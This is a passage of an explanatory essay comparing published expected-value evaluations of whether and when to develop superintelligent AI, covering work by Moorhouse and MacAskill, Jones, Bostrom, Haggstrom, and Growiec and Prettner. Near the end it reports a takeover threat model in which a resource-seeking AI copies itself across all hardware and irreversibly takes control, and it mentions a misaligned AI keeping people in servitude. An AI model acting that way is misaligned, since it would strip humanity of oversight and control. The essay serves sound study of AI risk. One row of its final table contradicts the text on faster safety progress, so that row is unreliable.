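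If utility levels off as a civilisation grows, common-sense utopia could already be close to 1, but Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that most views of this kind are still demanding. If the limit applies to the whole universe, which may contain countless other civilisations, humanity's contribution is too small for the levelling off to matter. If the limit applies only to what humanity adds, and separately to good and bad things, one star system of misery among 10²² stars could remove half the achievable value. Adding good and bad together before applying the limit avoids that result, but when vast amounts of each nearly cancel out, a tiny amount of extra good could turn a future no better than extinction into a near-perfect one.

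These drawbacks are real, but the paper's conclusion has one too. As the paper acknowledges, it would mean hoping for a 60% chance of a near-best future and a 40% chance of extinction rather than a guarantee of many futures that seem truly wonderful. The scale is defined so that this gamble is worth at least 0.54, since a near-best future is worth at least 0.9. Someone who finds the gamble clearly worse can therefore rate the wonderful future above 0.54. People may also be likely to hit a narrow target if they aim for it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) observes that very few ways of shaping metal produce an aircraft, yet aircraft are everywhere because people set out to build them.

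### Moral theories without a common unit

An evaluator needs a common unit to average moral theories, just as they do to average population views. The table gives Moorhouse and MacAskill's illustrative values for three utilitarian views that differ on whether value has limits.

| Future | No limits | Upper and lower limits | Upper limit only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best feasible | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Common-sense utopia | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
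| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst feasible | −1 | −1 | −10,000 |

With equal confidence in each of the three views, the average value of common-sense utopia is 0.53. This average assumes that the difference in value between extinction and the best feasible future is the same on all three. Multiplying every value in one view's column by a thousand would represent that view just as well, but it would greatly change the average.

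The paper compares two options. The safe one has a 90% chance of common-sense utopia and a 5% chance each of a near-best future and extinction. The ambitious one has a 70% chance of a near-best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. The next table takes the values above and sets a common unit for them in four ways, with a near-best future as the best outcome and dystopia as the worst. The units differ from row to row, so values can be compared only within a row.

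| What sets the common unit | Safe option | Ambitious option |
|---|---|---|
| The views agree on the gap from extinction to best | 0.53 | −333 |
| They agree on the gap from worst to extinction | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| They agree on the gap from worst to best | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Pairwise comparison | 167 | 1,667 |

Pairwise comparison relies on something that two views already seem to share. The first and third views both count suffering without limit, so they can share a unit for bad things. The second and third have the same upper limit, so they can share a unit for good things. Linking the two comparisons gives the first view, which has no limits, by far the most at stake.

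The first three methods depend on the best or worst feasible future, and therefore on how much of the universe we can reach. Around the 1920s, astronomers discovered that the reachable part is over a billion times larger than people had thought. Moorhouse and MacAskill object that, under these methods, this discovery should have cut the influence of the unlimited view on everyday choices to less than a billionth of what it was, which seems absurd.

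They find it more plausible to scale the views so that each has the same variance across possible outcomes, which gives no view higher stakes than another in general. In their calculation, this puts the safe option slightly ahead of the other. The result depends on which outcomes the evaluator includes and how likely each one is.

Another method is to choose one ordinary difference, such as whether someone stubs a toe today, and assume that every theory values it equally. *Beyond Existential Risk* warns that this method and equal variance can both lead to fanaticism. Suppose one theory implies that the best use of resources is a thousand times better than a typical use, and another implies that it is a hundred thousand times better. The second theory contributes more to the average unless the evaluator is at least a hundred times more confident in the first. A still more extreme theory can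 outweigh the second, and the expected value may have no finite limit.

An evaluator could avoid common units by treating the theories as a set of utility functions and ranking one option above another only when all the functions agree. Here the view with no limits favours the ambitious option and the other two favour the safe one, so the options stay unranked.

The example about digital minds also assumed that one unit of value is the same size on T1 and T2. If a unit on T2 were worth twice as much, B would be the better policy to lock in today. Waiting would still be better than locking in either policy, unless a unit on T2 were worth less than about 0.31 of a unit on T1. Disagreement about the relative size of the units is a further reason to put off the permanent decision.

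### More than avoiding catastrophe

Bostrom suggested a rule of thumb, Maxipok, that would avoid much of this difficulty. Under Maxipok, anyone pursuing the impartial good should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning one without an existential catastrophe. In the running example, the rule favours forgoing the system, however good F might be, because that option has no chance of X or L in the table.

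*Beyond Existential Risk* argues against the rule with an imagined choice about bioweapons. A strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction this century from 1% to 0%, but its permanent authoritarian control would make the future 5% less valuable. If P is the probability of avoiding catastrophe and K is the value of the future if we avoid it, and if catastrophe is worth nothing, the change in expected value is

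(P_new − P_old) × K_old + P_new × (K_new − K_old).

If the old value is 1, this comes to 0.01 × 1 + 1 × (−0.05) = −0.04. Following maxipok would mean choosing the world government even though it makes things worse overall.

The rule would be safe if almost every future were either nearly worthless or nearly as good as possible, because the second term would then rarely matter. Bostrom has mentioned the idea that sufficiently good civilisations would all eventually approach the best possible course. The paper replies that a stable dictatorship could have almost any value, depending on what the dictator wanted. Different groups could also divide up space and use their shares well or badly, which would produce every value in between.

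A second defence is that only extinction has permanent effects, while the effects of everything else fade. But this would support preventing the end of civilisation, not existential catastrophe in general. An AI system that killed everyone might build a lasting civilisation of its own, so the defence would give no reason to prioritise preventing an AI takeover. Extinction may also be less final than it seems. Forethought estimates that if most other mammals survived, there would be a more than 50% chance that another species would eventually rebuild civilisation. It also suggests that such replacements, including aliens, might make preventing human extinction 75% less valuable than it first appears. That figure is a guess, and it assumes the replacements would be about as good as we are.

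MacAskill uses simple arithmetic to show how much could depend on the quality of the future. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving this century, and a surviving humanity would achieve 10% of the best feasible value. Removing all risk to survival would add 0.2 × 0.1, or 2% of that value. Making the future as good as possible if we survive would add 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%. But nobody can do either completely, and MacAskill concedes that improving the quality of the future is probably harder. He concludes only that improving the future's quality and reducing the risk to survival are about equally important.

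When comparing actual options, it helps to estimate how much each one changes both quantities. In the running example, a delay scored 0.89 and going ahead scored 0.8375. If enforcing the delay required a global authority that made flourishing permanently 6% less valuable, the delay's score would fall to 0.90 × 0.94 + 0.04 × (−0.25) = 0.836. Going ahead immediately would then score slightly higher, even though it carries a 15% chance of extinction or lock-in, compared with 10% for the delay.

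## Published evaluations of whether and when to go ahead

The economist Charles Jones and the philosopher Nick Bostrom have both published evaluations that a reader can redo with a calculator. Neither includes lock-in, so each compares only F, S and X. With extinction at 0, going ahead is better than forgoing as long as the chance of extinction is below

1 − u(S)/u(F).

In the running example, S is worth 80% of F, so the limit would be 20% if lock-in were impossible. Jones and Bostrom calculate this ratio from growth rates, death rates and an assumed utility function, rather than from anyone's judgement about gambles. S is worth 93% of F in one of Jones's cases and 3% in Bostrom's simplest case.

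### How long to run a dangerous source of growth

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) imagines an AI that raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% risk of extinction for each year it runs. Society chooses only how many years, T, to run it. To keep the mathematics simple, Jones assumes that all the growth and risk arrive at once, and that the survivors then consume the same amount forever. The figures here come from the September 2023 draft of the paper, which appeared in a journal in 2024.

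Call the growth rate g and the yearly risk δ, and set today's consumption at 1. The chance of surviving is e^(−δT), and survivors consume c = e^(gT). Expected utility is therefore proportional to

e^(−δT) × u(e^(gT)).

The size of the population and the discount rate multiply the gains and the losses equally, so they drop out. Taking the logarithm and setting its derivative with respect to T to zero gives

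u(c) / [c × u′(c)] = g/δ.

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. One more year of AI adds g to consumption but has probability δ of losing that value. So society should run the AI until a year of life is worth g/δ years of consumption, which here is 10%/1% = 10.

Jones puts the value of a year of life today at 6 times annual consumption, because a year of an American's life is worth about $250,000 and the average American consumes about $40,000 a year. The answer then depends on how much consumption must grow for this value to rise from 6 to 10. With the usual formula for the utility of consumption and a curvature of 1, utility and the value of a year of life are both 6 + ln c, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's level. The value reaches 10 when ln c is 4, which means consumption has grown 55-fold. With a curvature of 2, utility is 7 −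 1/c and the value of a year of life is 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when c is 11/7, or after only about 57% growth.

| Curvature | Final consumption (today = 1) | Years of running the AI | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.6 | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 1.57 | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 1.27 | 2.4 | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, g/δ is 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so society should shut the AI down immediately at all three curvatures. Jones calls both risk figures "completely made up" and uses them only to show how the trade-off works.

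The results also depend on the value of a year of life, set above at 6 times annual consumption. Jones's 2025 paper used a higher figure for consumption, $56,000, which lowers this multiple to about 4.5. At a yearly risk of 2%, society should then run the AI for five years if the curvature is 1, accepting a 9.5% chance of extinction, or for about ten months if the curvature is 2, accepting a 1.7% chance.

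People with less to lose should accept more risk. If the curvature is 2, someone who consumes half the American average values a year of life at 7 × 0.5 − 1 = 2.5 years of their own consumption. At a yearly risk of 2%, this person would want the AI to run for more than five years, accepting a 10% chance of extinction, while the average American would want it turned off today.

Below a curvature of 1 the rule breaks down. Lashkari's reading of the evidence on wages and risk put the curvature between about 0.3 and 0.8. At 0.5, matching the value of 6 gives a utility of 4 + 2√c, and expected utility after T years is

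4e^(−0.01T) + 2e^(0.04T).

This never stops rising. After 400 years, humanity would have less than a 2% chance of having survived, and under the formula it would still be better to continue. If that seems absurd, it is a reason to reject the formula at very high consumption, but not necessarily to adopt a curvature of 2. Data on small risks don't establish that value either.

### A single gamble for unlimited wealth

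In a second model, Jones replaces the yearly risk with a one-time risk. If society adopts the AI, everyone dies immediately with probability δ. If they survive, consumption immediately becomes infinite, an extreme version of what some writers call a singularity. If society doesn't adopt the AI, consumption keeps growing at 2% a year.

Future utility has to be discounted before we can add it up. Jones uses 1% a year for impatience, after allowing for births, and adds a death rate of 1% a year. At the resulting 2%, a constant utility of 7 a year is worth 7/0.02 = 350 in total. That is the value of infinite consumption at a curvature of 2, since 1/c is then zero. Without the AI, 1/c starts at 1 and shrinks by 2% a year, so the total is

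7/0.02 − 1/(0.02 + 0.02) = 350 − 25 = 325.

The highest acceptable risk is 1 − 325/350, or 7.1%. At a curvature of 3, utility is 6.5 − 1/(2c²). Infinite consumption is then worth 325 and ordinary growth 316.7, so the highest acceptable risk is 2.6%.

These limits are low because Americans are already near the ceiling on utility. At a curvature of 2, today's life has a utility of 6 out of a possible 7, and ordinary growth would close most of the gap anyway. With growth of 10% a year, the limit is 4.9%, which is already most of the way to the limit in the infinite case. When the curvature is 1 or less, utility has no ceiling, and society should accept any risk short of certain extinction. Jones notes that economists mostly use curvatures above 1, but he also finds this result "unappealing", so the choice of utility function depends partly on a judgement about gambling with extinction.

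Longer lives change the result far more than wealth does. Suppose the AI also halves the death rate, from 1% to 0.5% a year, which doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. The discount rate falls to 1.5%, infinite consumption is worth 7/0.015, or about 467, and the limit rises to

1 − 325/467 = 30%.

At a curvature of 3, the limit rises to 27%. Extra wealth can only raise the utility of each year towards a ceiling of 7, while a lower death rate adds more years, each worth nearly as much as the last. Jones describes lower mortality and existential risk as "in the same units". The extra wealth makes little difference to the limit, which would still be 26% if the AI halved the death rate and left growth at 2%.

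Caring more about the future can then make the gamble more attractive. Jones lowers the discount rate so that, with a death rate of 1%, utility loses only 0.55% of its weight each year. If the AI only increases wealth, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, because more future utility is at stake. If it also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises to 91%, because utility then loses only 0.05% of its weight each year and total future utility becomes very large.

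Part of this comes from population growth, since more people are alive at any one time when people live longer. Jones therefore also considers a world lasting 10,000 years in which a million people are born every year, whatever the death rate. Halving the death rate doubles the population from 100 million to 200 million. With no discounting, society in this world should accept a risk of nearly one-half.

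### From 40 years of life to 1,400

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, starts from the possibility that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, could help people live longer. He compares developing it to having risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. He objects to the comparison with Russian roulette because not developing it isn't safe either, as about 170,000 people die every day. The analysis counts only people who are alive now.

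The average person alive today has about 40 years left, roughly the global life expectancy of 73 minus the median age. Bostrom assumes that a superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country. About 0.07% of such people die each year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1/0.0007, or 1,400 years. If x is the chance that launching the system kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when

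(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

so x must be below 1 − 40/1,400, or 97%. If medicine added only 20 years, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. If those 60 years were also twice as good as life today, it would be 67%.

Most of the difference between Bostrom's and Jones's results comes from the death rates they assume. Bostrom assumes that 2.5% of people die each year without the AI and 0.07% with it, while Jones assumes 1% and at best 0.5%. Using Bostrom's rates in Jones's second model, with a curvature of 2 and infinite consumption, raises the limit from 7% to 72%. The ceiling on the utility of consumption does little to weaken this argument, because it doesn't limit the value of living longer.

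The 97% also assumes that 1,400 years of life are exactly 35 times as good as 40. Bostrom doubts that people value years this way, since few would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining life and dying now. In later models he uses a curvature of 0.26, from health-economics studies in which utility rises roughly with the 0.74th power of the length of life. If everyone lived exactly 40 or exactly 1,400 years, the limit would be

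1 − (40/1,400)^0.74 = 93%.

With a bounded utility of years/(years + 40), 40 years score 0.5 and 1,400 years score 0.972, so the limit is

1 − 0.5/0.972 = 49%.

Even an infinite life would raise this only to 50%. Both calculations are illustrations. They ignore how much lifespans vary around each average, and the 40 in the bounded formula was chosen for convenience, without data to support it.

A smaller gamble can help a reader choose between a curvature of 0.26 and the bounded formula. With a curvature of 0.26, someone with 40 years left should accept up to a 40% risk of immediate death to get 80 years instead. With the bounded formula, the limit is 25%. Many people would refuse even the 25% risk, and describing their preferences would require a function that levels off even faster. Studies of ordinary lifespans can test the 40% figure, but they can't show how anyone would value their thousandth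 year.

The bounded formula also widens the gap between the risks that different people should accept. On the simple count of years, a person with 10 years left should accept a risk of 99%, and a person with 60 years left should accept 96%. With the bounded formula, the figures are 79% and 38%. Bostrom points out that the old, the sick and the miserable should generally want an earlier launch than people who are young and comfortable. He adds that giving extra weight to the worst off favours launching sooner.

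### How long to wait

Launching now and never launching are not the only options. In Bostrom's timing model, safety work reduces the risk by a fixed fraction each year, while people keep dying at 2.5% a year. Let P be the current chance of catastrophe, and r the rate at which it falls. Setting the benefit of a little more waiting equal to its cost gives

r × P + 0.0007 = 0.025 × (1 − P).

The left side is the fall in risk plus the small chance of dying in the same period after a successful launch. The right side is the chance of dying while waiting, multiplied by the chance that a launch would have worked. If the risk falls by 10% a year, r is 0.105 and the two sides are equal when P is 18.6%. P takes eight months to fall to that level from 20%, and 9.4 years from 50%.

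The table adds one assumption at a time, so each row keeps the assumptions above it.

| Assumptions | 20% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count years of life | 8 months | 9.4 years | Launch now |
| Discount the future at 3% a year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 29.1 years |
| Life is twice as good after launch | Launch now | 6.7 years | Launch now |
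| Curvature of 0.26 | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 4.4 years |

Discounting makes the biggest difference, because most of the 1,400 years are far away. At 3% a year, the 40 years are worth 18 and the 1,400 years only 33, so the highest risk at which launching now beats never launching falls from 97% to 44%. Doubling the quality of life after launch raises this limit to 72%, and adding curvature then lowers it to 61%.

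In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, faster safety progress can shorten the best delay. If the risk starts at 50% and we only count years of life, the best delay is 9.4 years when the risk falls by 10% a year, 3.9 years when it falls by 50%, and under a year when it falls by 99%. If progress is very slow, people die during the wait and the risk barely falls. The published table of delays gives 14.3 years for a 95% risk falling by 1% a year, but this is a misprint for 31.4. A reader found the error by rerunning the calculations and posted the correction under the paper.

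Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have a system capable of superintelligence, because they can then study the system itself. In one version of his model, the risk falls at an annual rate of 70% for 0.3 years, 25% for the next year, 5% or 10% for five years, and 2% after that. He finds that the best plan is often to develop such a system quickly and then pause for between a few months and a few years.

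The best pause lengths closely follow the assumed schedule. In 32 of the 44 cases where pausing is best, the pause lasts exactly 0.3, 1.3 or 6.3 years, which is when one of the phases ends and progress slows. Nobody has measured how fast safety research would go with such a system. If the fast phase lasted three years instead of a few months, many of the best pauses would be longer.

The best length of pause also depends on progress in ordinary medicine, because a cure for ageing that didn't require superintelligence would remove most of the reason to hurry. If a capable system exists today with a 50% risk, and safety progress slows to 5% a year after the first two phases, the best pause is 1.3 years. If other medical advances reduced the death rate to 0.07% without a launch, it would be 6.3 years, and with a discount rate of 1.5% it would be 14.9 years.

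Bostrom also adds safety tests. Developers don't know the system's risk, which is equally likely to be any of seven values from 1% to 99%, and each test fails with a probability equal to the current risk. The best policy is to launch after good results and keep working after bad ones. With the schedule just described, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 years to about 5 and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. If the third phase is faster, testing shortens the wait from 6.3 years to 4.2 and raises the risk slightly, from 15.4% to 16.9%, so better information doesn't necessarily lead to more caution. Testing raises expected utility in both cases.

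### One shared risk or many separate ones

Jones acknowledges that his model treats a 10% chance of extinction the same as the certain death of 10% of the population. In both cases, each person has a 10% chance of dying. Harsanyi's premises lead to the same conclusion, because they imply that if two prospects are equally good for each person, they are equally good overall. Many people feel that the two cases are different, and Jones says this could justify accepting less risk.

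Bostrom's model has the same feature. Bostrom notes in a footnote that the probability of doom can stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies. The reader who found the misprint in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* used this to construct a deal that kills 97% of people for certain and gives the other 3% a life expectancy of 1,400 years. The simple model ranks this deal equal to a 97% chance that everyone dies. The reader thought almost everyone would find the deal horrifying, and that the 97% risk of extinction is even worse, because the surviving 3% could rebuild humanity.

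Bostrom replied that the 97% only marks the point at which launching stops increasing life expectancy, and was never meant as an acceptable risk. He added that the simple model leaves out diminishing returns and how the benefits are distributed. He also gave two reasons to treat the deals differently. Killing a random part of the population may be worse than allowing technology to advance, even if the numbers are the same. Choosing the victims by lottery would also leave very unequal results, even though everyone would have the same chance.

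These replies explain why someone might reject the certain deaths and still accept the shared risk, but they don't answer the point about rebuilding. Suppose survival would lead to ten trillion future people, as in the earlier example. A 97% chance of extinction prevents 9.7 trillion lives in expectation, while the certain deaths leave 240 million survivors and might prevent far fewer. The shared risk is therefore much worse for an evaluator who gives future lives substantial weight. If the evaluator counts only people alive now, inequality is a reason to think the certain deaths are worse, and the two deals are equally bad only if inequality doesn't matter.

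### Future people, preferences and consent

The most common complaint about the paper was that it left out future generations. One commenter argued that the choice of whom to count practically determines the answer, because if only the present generation matters and only AI can save it from ageing, that generation should gamble nearly everything on AI. Earlier generations could have used the same reasoning to bet humanity's survival on any faint hope of immortality.

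Bostrom answered that he treats this view as one part of a more complex ethics, not as the whole truth. He considers it worth studying separately, and had planned a companion analysis focused on existential risk. He added that governments put little weight on people who might live in the distant future. The critics replied that politicians would still be appalled by extinction, even if everyone alive could first live out a happy life.

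The reader who found the misprint also calculated how a modest concern for future generations would change the best launch date. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the best date for people who care only about themselves is after eight months, when the risk is nearly 19% and their life expectancy is about 1,120 years. If they would give up 10% of that for future generations, leaving about 1,008 years, they could wait 11 years, and the risk would fall to about 6%. Life expectancy falls slowly with further delay, so small changes in what people care about can move the best date by a decade.

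The same reader worried that the model would postpone the launch forever, because if the best delay is three years and people still have 40 years left when they recalculate next year, the answer might be three years again. The new delay will be shorter if they use the new, lower risk. Following the model amounts to launching once the risk falls to a fixed level, and each year of progress brings the risk closer to that level. A government could still keep finding excuses to postpone, a danger Bostrom discusses separately.

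The omission of lock-in is harder to correct. One commenter pointed out that a badly aligned AI, or one aligned only to the powerful, could do worse than kill people, for example by keeping them in permanent servitude. Suppose every failure gave people 1,400 years of life as bad as life after a successful launch would be good. Launching would then increase the balance of good years over bad only if the chance of failure were below 49%, instead of 97%. An evaluator who thinks misery counts for more than happiness would set the limit even lower.

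In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom also objects that the analysis mostly ignores what people want. Haggstrom expects that most people, if asked what chance of an AI apocalypse they would accept in return for living to 1,000, would be baffled rather than give a figure like 20% or 95%. If people's answers conflict with the model, launching AI for their own good would be paternalistic. Haggstrom wants informed consent from at least a solid majority of the world's population, and criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent.

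In the comments, Bostrom said that analysing a patient's options is compatible with leaving the decision to the patient. That is true of a patient, who can refuse the operation, but nobody can refuse a launch that puts everyone at risk. Consent is still a separate question from which prospect is better, as in the flooded valley example, and a person deciding whether to consent would need some estimate of the benefits.

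Bostrom says that the analysis doesn't by itself support any policy. He lists many ways a pause could backfire. For example, developers might move to less careful countries, armies might take over the research, or a temporary ban might become permanent. Haggstrom doesn't think this disclaimer excuses Bostrom, and holds him responsible for choosing to study the case for speed first. That complaint is about research priorities and doesn't affect whether the calculations are correct.

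### A planner who would often refuse

Growiec and Prettner make much more pessimistic assumptions about control. They assume that AI able to do every economically valuable task better than people will take over important decisions. Companies would hand over decisions to cut costs, competitors would have to follow, and an AI pursuing almost any goal would seek resources. Copies of the software could run on all available hardware, so one system would probably end up in charge, and nobody could reverse the takeover.

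In their good scenario, the system's goals match human flourishing, and the economy eventually grows as fast as computing power, which has historically grown by 20–30% a year. In the bad ones, humanity goes extinct at the takeover or later, for example once a misaligned system has gained a new capability. They conclude that a planner acting for humanity would often prefer not to develop the technology if the risk of extinction couldn't be reduced to zero. This conclusion changes only if the utility from consumption is unbounded, and even then the planner would pay a great deal to reduce the risk.

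In Jones's second model, faster growth raises the limit on acceptable risk only slightly. At a curvature of 2, the limit is 4.9% for growth of 10% a year, 6.1% for growth of 25%, and 7.1% for infinite consumption. If consumption became infinite now but extinction came ten years later, the limit would still be only 8.7%. The paper cites estimates of 10–25% from leaders of AI companies, which are above all of these limits but below the 30% limit that applies if AI also halves the death rate. The case for refusing therefore depends heavily on how much AI would improve medicine.

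### Inputs that changed the verdict

Unless otherwise noted in the table, Jones's single gamble assumes a utility curvature of 2 and infinite consumption, and Bostrom's limit uses undiscounted years of life. The delay calculations assume an initial risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year.

| Evaluation | Input changed | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Jones, yearly risk of 1% | Curvature from 1 to 2 | Accepted chance of extinction falls from 33% to 4% |
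| Jones, curvature of 1 | Yearly risk from 1% to 2% | Accepted chance falls from 33% to 0 |
| Jones, curvature of 1, yearly risk of 2% | Value of a year of life from 6 to 4.5 | Accepted chance rises from 0 to 9.5% |
| Jones, single gamble | Curvature from 2 to 3 | Limit falls from 7.1% to 2.6% |
| Jones, single gamble | AI halves the death rate | Limit rises from 7.1% to 30% |
| Jones, single gamble | Bostrom's death rates | Limit rises from 7.1% to 72% |
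| Bostrom, launch now or never | AI adds 20 years of life, not 1,360 | Limit falls from 97% to 33% |
| Bostrom, launch now or never | Discount rate from 0 to 3% | Limit falls from 97% to 44% |
| Bostrom, launch now or never | Curvature from 0 to 0.26 | Limit falls from 97% to 93% |
| Bostrom, launch now or never | Bounded utility of years/(years + 40) | Limit falls from 97% to 49% |
| Bostrom, launch now or never | Failure means 1,400 years of misery, not death | Limit falls from 97% to 49% |
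| Bostrom, best delay | Risk falls by 50% a year, not 10% | Delay rises from 8 months to 2.6 years |
| Bostrom, best delay | Discount rate from 0 to 3% | Delay rises from 8 months to 2.6 years |
| Bostrom, best delay | People give up 10% of life expectancy for future generations | Delay rises from 8 months to 11 years |
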